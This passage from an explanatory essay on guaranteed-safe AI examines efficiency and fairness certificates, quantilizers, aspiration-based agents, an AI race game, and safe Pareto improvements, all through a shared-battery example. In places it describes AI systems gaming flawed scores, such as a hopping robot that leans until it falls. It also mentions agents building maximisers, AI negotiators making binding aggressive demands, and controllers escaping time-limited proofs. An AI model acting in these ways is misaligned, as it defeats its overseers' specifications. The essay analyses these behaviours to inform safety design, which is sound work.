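This kind of efficiency counts disturbance against a policy, which the parties' efficiency certificate does not. Suppose two policies both give the districts (6, 3), but one drains the reserve and the other leaves it alone. Both pass the ordinary efficiency test because the districts' gains are the same, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition rules out the one that drains the reserve. A framework could require a certificate of this kind, though only for disturbances that the world model records.

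### Milder optimisation

Much of the danger in these results comes from optimising without limit. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can supply about people's preferences, some goal pursued with some degree of optimisation does better than acting without any information. The theorem doesn't identify the right degree, but it shows that moderate optimisation can be worthwhile when full optimisation is disastrous.

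Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to optimise less. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as the actions people would normally take, and picks at random from the best few per cent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the best tenth causes on average at most ten times as much harm as drawing from the whole trusted distribution, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. Choosing from the best hundredth raises the limit to a hundred times.

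Suppose the districts trust 1,000 operating plans that engineers have used before, with weighted gains spread evenly from 2 to 12. The best hundred score between 11 and 12, averaging 11.5. If one of the 1,000 plans has a dangerous flaw that the world model misses, a random draw from all of them picks it one time in a thousand, and a quantilizer that draws at random from the best hundred picks it at most one time in a hundred. A maximiser might pick it every time, because the model's error can be why the plan scores well.

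The quantilizer scores 11.5, so it fails an efficiency test that requires 12. It would pass a test that tolerated a small shortfall, since a shortfall of 0.5 means that no allowed policy could give both districts more than about £167,000 a year extra. Mild optimisation loses little here because many trusted plans are nearly as good as the best one.

An exact test can also accept a quantilizer if the districts choose the allowed policies differently. Suppose they allow only lotteries that pick no plan more than ten times as often as a random draw would. The best such lottery puts as much probability as allowed on the hundred best plans, so no allowed lottery scores more than 11.5. The quantilizer reaches that limit, so it is efficient. Requiring optimality therefore conflicts with mild optimisation only if the requirement covers every policy that is safe according to the model. If it covers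 a set of policies that people have good reason to trust, it requires the AI to be as useful as possible within that set.

The districts then have to trust the distribution instead. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody inspects the apple. But it also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the AI picks from the best tenth every month instead of once a year, a particular sequence of twelve choices can become up to 10¹² times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and the protection disappears, so the districts would have to quantilize over plans for the whole year.

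The guarantee also depends on what the goal leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that quantilization is useful when the missing part of people's preferences can bring large losses but only limited gains. If it can bring unlimited gains but only limited losses, either full optimisation or imitation of the trusted behaviour has a better guarantee.

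Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control problems, giving each system a flawed score and measuring its true performance. Systems that fully optimised the flawed score performed badly in all three. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and the optimiser leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimisers on every problem. They clearly beat imitation of the human demonstrations in the hopping problem, but only when choosing from the top-scoring 1%. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation. These are small experiments, but they suggest that quantilizing protects against a bad score more reliably than it improves on human practice. Building a quantilizer from a large model may also be difficult. In an exchange in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people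 behind a proposal to make AI systems risk-averse called training quantilizers an open problem.

*Aspiration-based* agents avoid maximising. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), people give the agent a set of acceptable expected totals for several measures. The agent finds a policy whose expected totals fall within the set, and uses performance and safety criteria to choose among the policies that qualify. It never combines the measures into a single number.

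For the battery, the districts might ask for between 5 and 6 for A and between 2 and 2.5 for B. The highest weighted gain in this range is 6 + 2 × 2.5 = 11, so every qualifying policy gives up at least 1 in weighted gain, enough to hold a tenth of the battery in reserve. A safety criterion such as "change as little as possible" would then favour policies that keep the reserve. Ordinary constraint proofs could show that the totals are in range if they cover the ceilings as well as the floors. No policy in the range could have an efficiency certificate over the full set of safe policies.

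Even with a ceiling, an AI may take drastic steps if it must be almost certain of reaching a modest target. MIRI discusses the related worry that an agent seeking only a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantilizer avoids this if building a maximiser is very unusual in the trusted distribution. An aspiration-based agent has to rely on its safety criteria, and anything they omit is unprotected, like the hospital's reserve.

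## Whether waste and unfairness are safety problems

Requiring efficiency can make a system less safe when its specification leaves something out, but leaving efficiency and fairness to chance may be dangerous too. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* concludes that nobody can meaningfully assess AI safety without asking how AI's harms fall on different groups. Which guarantee would help depends on how failing to produce gains, or dividing them badly, leads to harm. A wasteful safe system might lose to an unsafe one. A party that gets little might leave or fight. Withholding a benefit might itself be a harm, and whoever selects the policy might use the surplus to gain power.

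### Losing to a less safe rival

In the founding thesis, Dalrymple writes that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". If the districts switch to an unchecked controller because it earns far more than Wasteful, the proof that Wasteful is safe no longer protects anyone. This argument assumes that such a controller exists, that the districts are free to choose it, and that they would accept its risks for the extra income.

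An appendix to the thesis turns this into a game between two players, who could be countries or companies. Each either commits to safe designs or builds mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that works as intended is worth 1. Dalrymple puts the chance of an accident at 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with a safe design. A player who loses to mainstream AI gets 10% of the winner's payoff, while a player who loses to a safe design gets at least 99%, because Dalrymple expects safe designs to serve everyone. Players who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a safe player beats a mainstream one only 5% of the time.

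A safe design delivers a fraction α of the value of mainstream AI. For the first T years, while the world is still at risk from dangerous AI, the players use only safe designs and get a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn. After that they get the full value. Dalrymple discounts each later year by 5.33%, the US central bank's interest rate when he wrote, so that γ = 1/1.0533 and:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

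For his hoped-for outcome, T is 10 years and α₀ is 16.9%. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, α is about 0.66, and the expected payoffs are:

| A player's choice | If the other chooses safe | If the other chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

A player who breaks a safe pact gets a reward of 0.51. The defector wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, so they contribute 0.475. The races it loses to a safe design add about 0.03. Neither player gains by leaving the pact, because each gets 0.66 when both are safe. When both are unsafe, neither gains by turning safe alone, because its reward would fall from 0.28 to 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both defect.

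Dalrymple says a safe pact is stable if the restriction lasts less than 15 years and safe AI delivers more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value during that time. His equations give a boundary close to that. The pact is stable when α is at least 0.51, so 5% is enough for about 14 years. For restrictions of up to 13 years, the pact would hold even if safe AI delivered no value, because the players value what comes afterwards. The table gives the smallest α₀ that keeps the pact stable, for two beliefs about how dangerous mainstream AI is.

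| Length of the restriction | Mainstream accident risk 50% | Mainstream accident risk 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 40% |
| 15 years | 9% | 55% |
| 20 years | 23% | 63% |
| 30 years | 37% | 69% |
| Permanent | 51% | 76% |

Reckless earns the two districts £30 million a year. Wasteful earns 20% of that and the even mix 30%. If safe AI did as well against unconstrained AI as these policies do against Reckless, and the players estimated the accident risk at 50%, either policy would sustain a 15-year pact and neither would sustain a 30-year one. Only pacts of about 19 to 23 years would hold under the even mix but fail under Wasteful.

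The argument from competition therefore supports a performance threshold, not proof of optimality. The threshold compares a system with its unsafe rivals, whereas an efficiency certificate compares it with other safe policies, so whether a system is efficient doesn't settle whether it performs well enough to keep its users. The upper limit in an efficiency certificate is still useful, because it can show that no safe policy meets the threshold. If the districts would abandon any controller that earned less than £15 million a year, half of what Reckless earns, then a proof that no safe policy earns more than £12 million would show before any training that the harm limit and the threshold conflict.

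Waste still matters somewhat, because each player in a stag hunt has to trust the other. In a ten-year pact with returns like Wasteful's, a player should choose safe only if it thinks the other is at least 55% likely to do so. With returns like the even mix's, 49% is enough. Players could use a proved gap to work out how much more trust they needed because of the waste, and a small gap would be nearly as good as none.

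The players' beliefs about accidents matter far more. For a ten-year pact, lowering the believed risk from 50% to 25% raises the required α₀ from zero to 40%, the most that the safe battery policy with the largest total income could deliver. Dalrymple chose 50% to represent minimal confidence either way, not from data, so the model is better evidence about which quantities matter than about the real thresholds.

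With international consensus now less likely, Ammann's May 2026 thesis concentrates on making society more resilient. She expects organisations to miss out on useful AI because they can't trust it. For these organisations, the alternative to guaranteed-safe AI is often their existing way of working, not unsafe AI, so the threshold is lower. For example, using a battery wastefully is already better than leaving it idle. Companies racing to build the most capable systems would compare guaranteed-safe AI with unsafe AI, which is a harder test, and a proof of good performance can't create the agreement that the model's pact requires.

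### Parties who leave or fight

Dalrymple's model assumes that a player who loses to a safe design keeps at least 99% of the winner's payoff, so shares are nearly equal. If the loser kept only 10%, as it does with mainstream AI, each player would get 0.36 from a joint commitment to safety and 0.48 from breaking it. The pact would fail even though the safe designs were as productive as before. With his other numbers unchanged, the loser has to keep about half of the winner's payoff for the pact to hold. So in this model an unfair division can undermine safety while moderate waste does not, and the remedy is a minimum share for the loser, not any particular bargain.

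The battery districts are in a similar position. Under All-to-A, district B has no reason to stay in the scheme. If B left and the battery stood idle, that would be a loss but not a danger. B's departure becomes a safety problem if its alternative is dangerous, for example if B could run its half of the battery with an unchecked controller, gaining £2 million a year at twenty times the permitted harm. Guaranteeing B at least £2 million a year removes this incentive, and an ordinary constraint proof can establish that guarantee.

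With more than two parties, groups can leave together. Suppose three towns share £12 million a year, and any two could earn £8 million without the third, while a town alone would earn nothing. To keep all three, every pair must receive at least £8 million between them, and only an equal split of £4 million each achieves this. If a pair could earn £9 million, no division would keep all three. Floors for groups can determine the whole division without appealing to fairness, though with 20 parties there are about a million groups to check.

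Floors don't stop the parties from fighting over what remains above them. When a regulator caps district A's gain at 8, A can ask for 6 under Nash's rule and B for 3.6 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Meeting both demands would take a weighted gain of 13.2, but the maximum is 12. The Center on Long-Term Risk researches how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems. Its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* warns of a more dangerous version of this conflict, in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource before either can see what the other has done.

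Its agenda builds on Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They imagine people who send representatives to play a game for them, and ask whether the people can change the representatives' instructions so that everybody does at least as well, without assuming anything about how likely the representatives are to play one way or another. DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a general definition. Let p be the programs the parties would have used to bargain, and f a change to those programs. The change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if:

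for every p, u_i(f(p)) ≥ u_i(p) for every party *i*, and for some p at least one party does strictly better

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over territory. They agree instead to hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both avoid the war's destruction without reducing their chances of getting the territory.

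Suppose that when talks over the battery fail, each district cuts the cables it controls, which costs each of them £2 million a year. The districts could tell their negotiating programs to make the same demands as before, but to leave the battery idle if the demands clash. Successful talks would end as before, and failed talks would leave each district at 0 instead of −2. Neither district would have to accept the other's idea of a fair share.

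Another version uses a *surrogate goal*. District A gives its negotiator a harmless extra goal, such as keeping a worthless digital token, and has it respond to threats against the token as it would to threats against A's power supply. If B threatens the token because that is slightly easier, and talks then fail, A loses the token but nobody loses power.

An efficiency certificate has to cover every policy, but a proof of a safe Pareto improvement only has to compare the new arrangement with the old one for every way the parties might bargain. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding such an improvement is NP-complete under some specific assumptions about how the representatives play. The search can therefore be very hard, but a correct answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, so an untrusted AI can do the search and a trusted checker can verify the result.

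Making conflict less destructive can lead the parties to demand more. Suppose district A can ask for 6, which B is sure to accept, or for 8, which B might refuse. If refusal leads to cut cables, asking for 8 is worth the risk only if B is at least 80% likely to accept. Under a new arrangement in which refusal merely leaves the battery idle, 75% is enough. So if the chance is 78%, the new arrangement makes asking for 8 A's better choice, and B's expected gain falls from 3 to about 1.6. B would be right to reject the arrangement unless A's demands were the same whether or not B joined, a condition the Center on Long-Term Risk calls participation independence.

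The parties may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the territory example, one side might accept only a lottery weighted by military strength and the other only an even lottery. DiGiovanni and colleagues show how parties can avoid this problem if they commit independently, can read each other's programs, and don't expect taking part to make others bargain harder against them. Each party then has its own reason to adopt a strategy that, if everyone does the same, guarantees it at least what it would have received by conceding everything to the others.

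For the battery, conceding everything means getting nothing, so the result guarantees only (0, 0). It prevents the cut cables but allows an idle battery. If the districts first agree on floors of 4 and 2, the worst they can get by conceding is (4, 2), so that becomes the guarantee. A safe Pareto improvement limits the damage from conflict, but how much the parties can count on if they never agree depends on the floors.

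This is mostly theory so far. The Center tentatively expects capable AI systems to use such arrangements by default, but reports from informal experience that current models mostly reason poorly about them. It also warns that developers could rule them out by accident. A rule against changing an AI's values without human approval would block a surrogate goal when nobody was available to approve it. A safety specification that listed every permitted negotiating move could have the same effect.

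The risk of defection is therefore a reason to guarantee each party at least the value of its outside option, and to prove a limit on how bad the outcome can be if talks fail. A bargaining certificate can reassure parties who have already agreed on a bargaining rule, but parties who haven't agreed on one are the most likely to fight.

### Benefits withheld

Some benefits are so important that withholding them does harm. For example, there might be a 1% chance each winter that a power cut kills somebody in district B, and reserving a tenth of the battery for the local hospital would reduce that chance to 0.1%. Idle would still pass the harm formula in the founding thesis, which doesn't count deaths that would also have happened if the AI had done nothing.

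Leaving out such deaths is partly deliberate. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple wants specifications during the programme to concentrate on harm that comes from within the system. That is a reasonable place to start, since it is easier to hold an engineer to account for a battery fire than for a power cut that the battery might have prevented. But when people depend on a system, it is often hard to separate the harm it causes from the harm it fails to prevent. If the hospital sold its diesel generator because the districts promised it battery power, and the battery then fails to supply that power, the hospital is worse off than if nobody had built the battery. The formula still misses this harm, because its do-nothing history begins after the sale.

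The districts could move the starting point of that history back to before the promise, or replace "do nothing" with an ordinary standard of service. But with a standard of service, an AI could break the limit by failing to save somebody whom the standard controller would have saved, even if it saved many more people overall. A simpler remedy is an absolute limit, such as a chance below 0.2% that anybody in district B dies in a power cut, whatever the cause. An ordinary constraint proof can show that a controller meets this limit. Idle would fail, and so would All-to-A if it left the hospital without power, even though All-to-A is efficient in money.

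A floor is enough here because the hospital's need has a limit, and power beyond that need makes nobody safer. The case for measuring waste is stronger when every extra unit saves somebody. An AI might schedule the production of a drug for 1,000 patients, all of whom will die without it. Its proven floor is 900 patients, and its schedule treats 920. If another safe schedule would treat 960, then 40 people die because of waste even though the proof of the floor is valid.

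An optimality gap would reveal the problem. If the AI could prove that no permitted schedule treats more than 970 patients, the health service would know that a better schedule might save up to 50 more lives, and could pay for a longer search. Proving that the gap is exactly zero might take far more computation than proving that it is at most one patient, and would add little.

If specifications treated every withheld benefit as harm, only optimal systems would pass, leaving no safe backup to switch to when verification failed. The argument from omission therefore supports specifications that name the needs they protect and set a level for each. It does not support a bargaining certificate, because Nash's rule treats B's £3 million the same way whether it keeps a hospital running or pays for street decorations.

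### When the selector takes the surplus

A selector can pass every harm check and keep the gains for itself. If the battery's operator runs All-to-A but pays the income into its own account, it takes £12 million a year while still meeting both districts' harm limits and floors of zero.

Whether an efficiency certificate would expose this depends on who counts as a party. If the operator counts, the policy is efficient, because giving either district anything would leave the operator with less. If only the districts count, the policy's payoffs are (0, 0) and Wasteful dominates it. Requiring efficiency among the districts therefore protects them from an outside operator, but so would a simple constraint, such as a proved ceiling of £500,000 a year on the operator's income.

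Neither protects district B when the selector works for district A. Giving everything to A is efficient among the districts, so only a requirement about shares rules it out. The requirement could be a pair of floors that leave little to divide above them, or a bargaining certificate. Either way, someone must set the terms before the selector can influence them.

The selector may also help set the terms. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play. The principal may want to favour one of the players, the group's shared preferences, or its own. An operator who sided with district B could raise B's gain from 3 to 3.6 by capping A's gain at 8 and adopting the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The result would come with a valid bargaining certificate, but the certificate would not show why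 the operator had chosen that rule.

An unfair division is not a safety failure in itself, and the argument from capture also has to assume that money buys control. Money could do so by shifting the disagreement point. Over five years, All-to-A gives district A £30 million more than the even mix would. If A spends part of that on its own battery, worth £4 million a year, the true Nash bargain moves from (6, 3) to (8, 2). A bargaining certificate adopted by the districts in the sixth year would then certify a division that favours A because of the earlier capture. District A might also pay for the experts who review the harm limit, or for a campaign to loosen it.

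For a battery, these effects are small and a court could probably reverse them. But an AI that managed a large part of an economy could give its selector enough resources to control the institutions that write specifications and run checkers. Ammann lists a version of this among the programme's open problems, asking whether institutions can absorb the technology without people losing the ways they keep those institutions broadly in line with their interests, and how to share the benefits widely.

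As a partial safeguard, the founding thesis proposed that a diverse board control any release by the organisation that trained the models. The board's sole mission would have been to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity and society substantially exceed the risks. All-to-A could pass that test easily, since it has the largest total income of any safe policy. The board could still refuse an unfair policy that passed, but B would be relying on the board's judgement rather than on a proof.

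### Temporary and permanent losses

davidad's 2022 plan offers a reply to all these worries, because he meant it as a stopgap with time-limited policies. The "astronomical waste" he feared, meaning the loss of most of the value that the far future could hold, would come from keeping the restrictions for good. If they are temporary, the waste may be a tolerable price for surviving a dangerous period.

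The size of that loss depends on how much people care about later years. Wasteful earns the districts £3 million a year less in total than the even mix. At the interest rate in Dalrymple's game model, losing that for ever is equivalent to losing about £58 million today, and the first ten years account for £23 million of it. In a further test he uses a rate of 1% to represent concern for the distant future. A permanent loss is then equivalent to about £302 million, of which the first ten years account for only £29 million. So the more people care about the future, the less ten years of waste should matter to them compared with the danger of making it permanent.

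This reasoning works for income, which later gains can replace, but not for patients who die because an AI scheduled drug production badly, or for a hospital that loses power next winter. Floors on urgent needs have to apply from the first day, however short the policy's term.

Permanent restriction would also weaken the argument that safe AI can compete. In the game model, α then equals α₀, and the pact needs safe AI to deliver 51% of unconstrained value even if the players estimate the accident risk at 50%, but no safe battery policy earns more than 40% of what Reckless earns. A restriction that people expect to be permanent may therefore fail sooner than one with a credible end.

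When the term expires, the outcome depends on what happens if the districts don't agree on a new policy. If the battery goes idle, the disagreement point is (0, 0), and Nash's rule gives (6, 3) whatever the old policy was. If the old policy continues until both districts agree to change it, it becomes the disagreement point. From Wasteful, at (3, 3), the new bargain is (4.5, 3.75), so both districts gain from renegotiating. From All-to-A, at (12, 0), the policy can't change, because A would lose from any policy that gave B something.

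Waste is thus easier for people to undo than unfairness. Even when each party can veto a change, they all have a reason to remove waste if they know it exists, which a proved gap would show. An unfair but efficient policy gives the favoured party a reason to block every alternative. That party could even defend the policy by citing its efficiency certificate, which would correctly show that no change would benefit everyone.

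A fixed term also protects the parties only if the system's actions during the term don't limit their options afterwards. In the revised thesis, Dalrymple asks for guarantees over a finite period, and a ten-year harm proof could be valid for a controller that leaves the battery unusable in the eleventh year. The controller might also sign supply contracts that outlast the term, or make hasty commitments that rule out better arrangements later, which the Center on Long-Term Risk fears early AI systems could do.

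The districts can cover much of this with constraint proofs about the final state. They could require that when the term ends, the battery very probably keeps at least 80% of its capacity, no contract signed by the AI remains in force, and each district still controls its own half of the grid connection. These requirements need no comparison with other policies, and they leave the districts able to correct a division that turns out to be wasteful or unfair.
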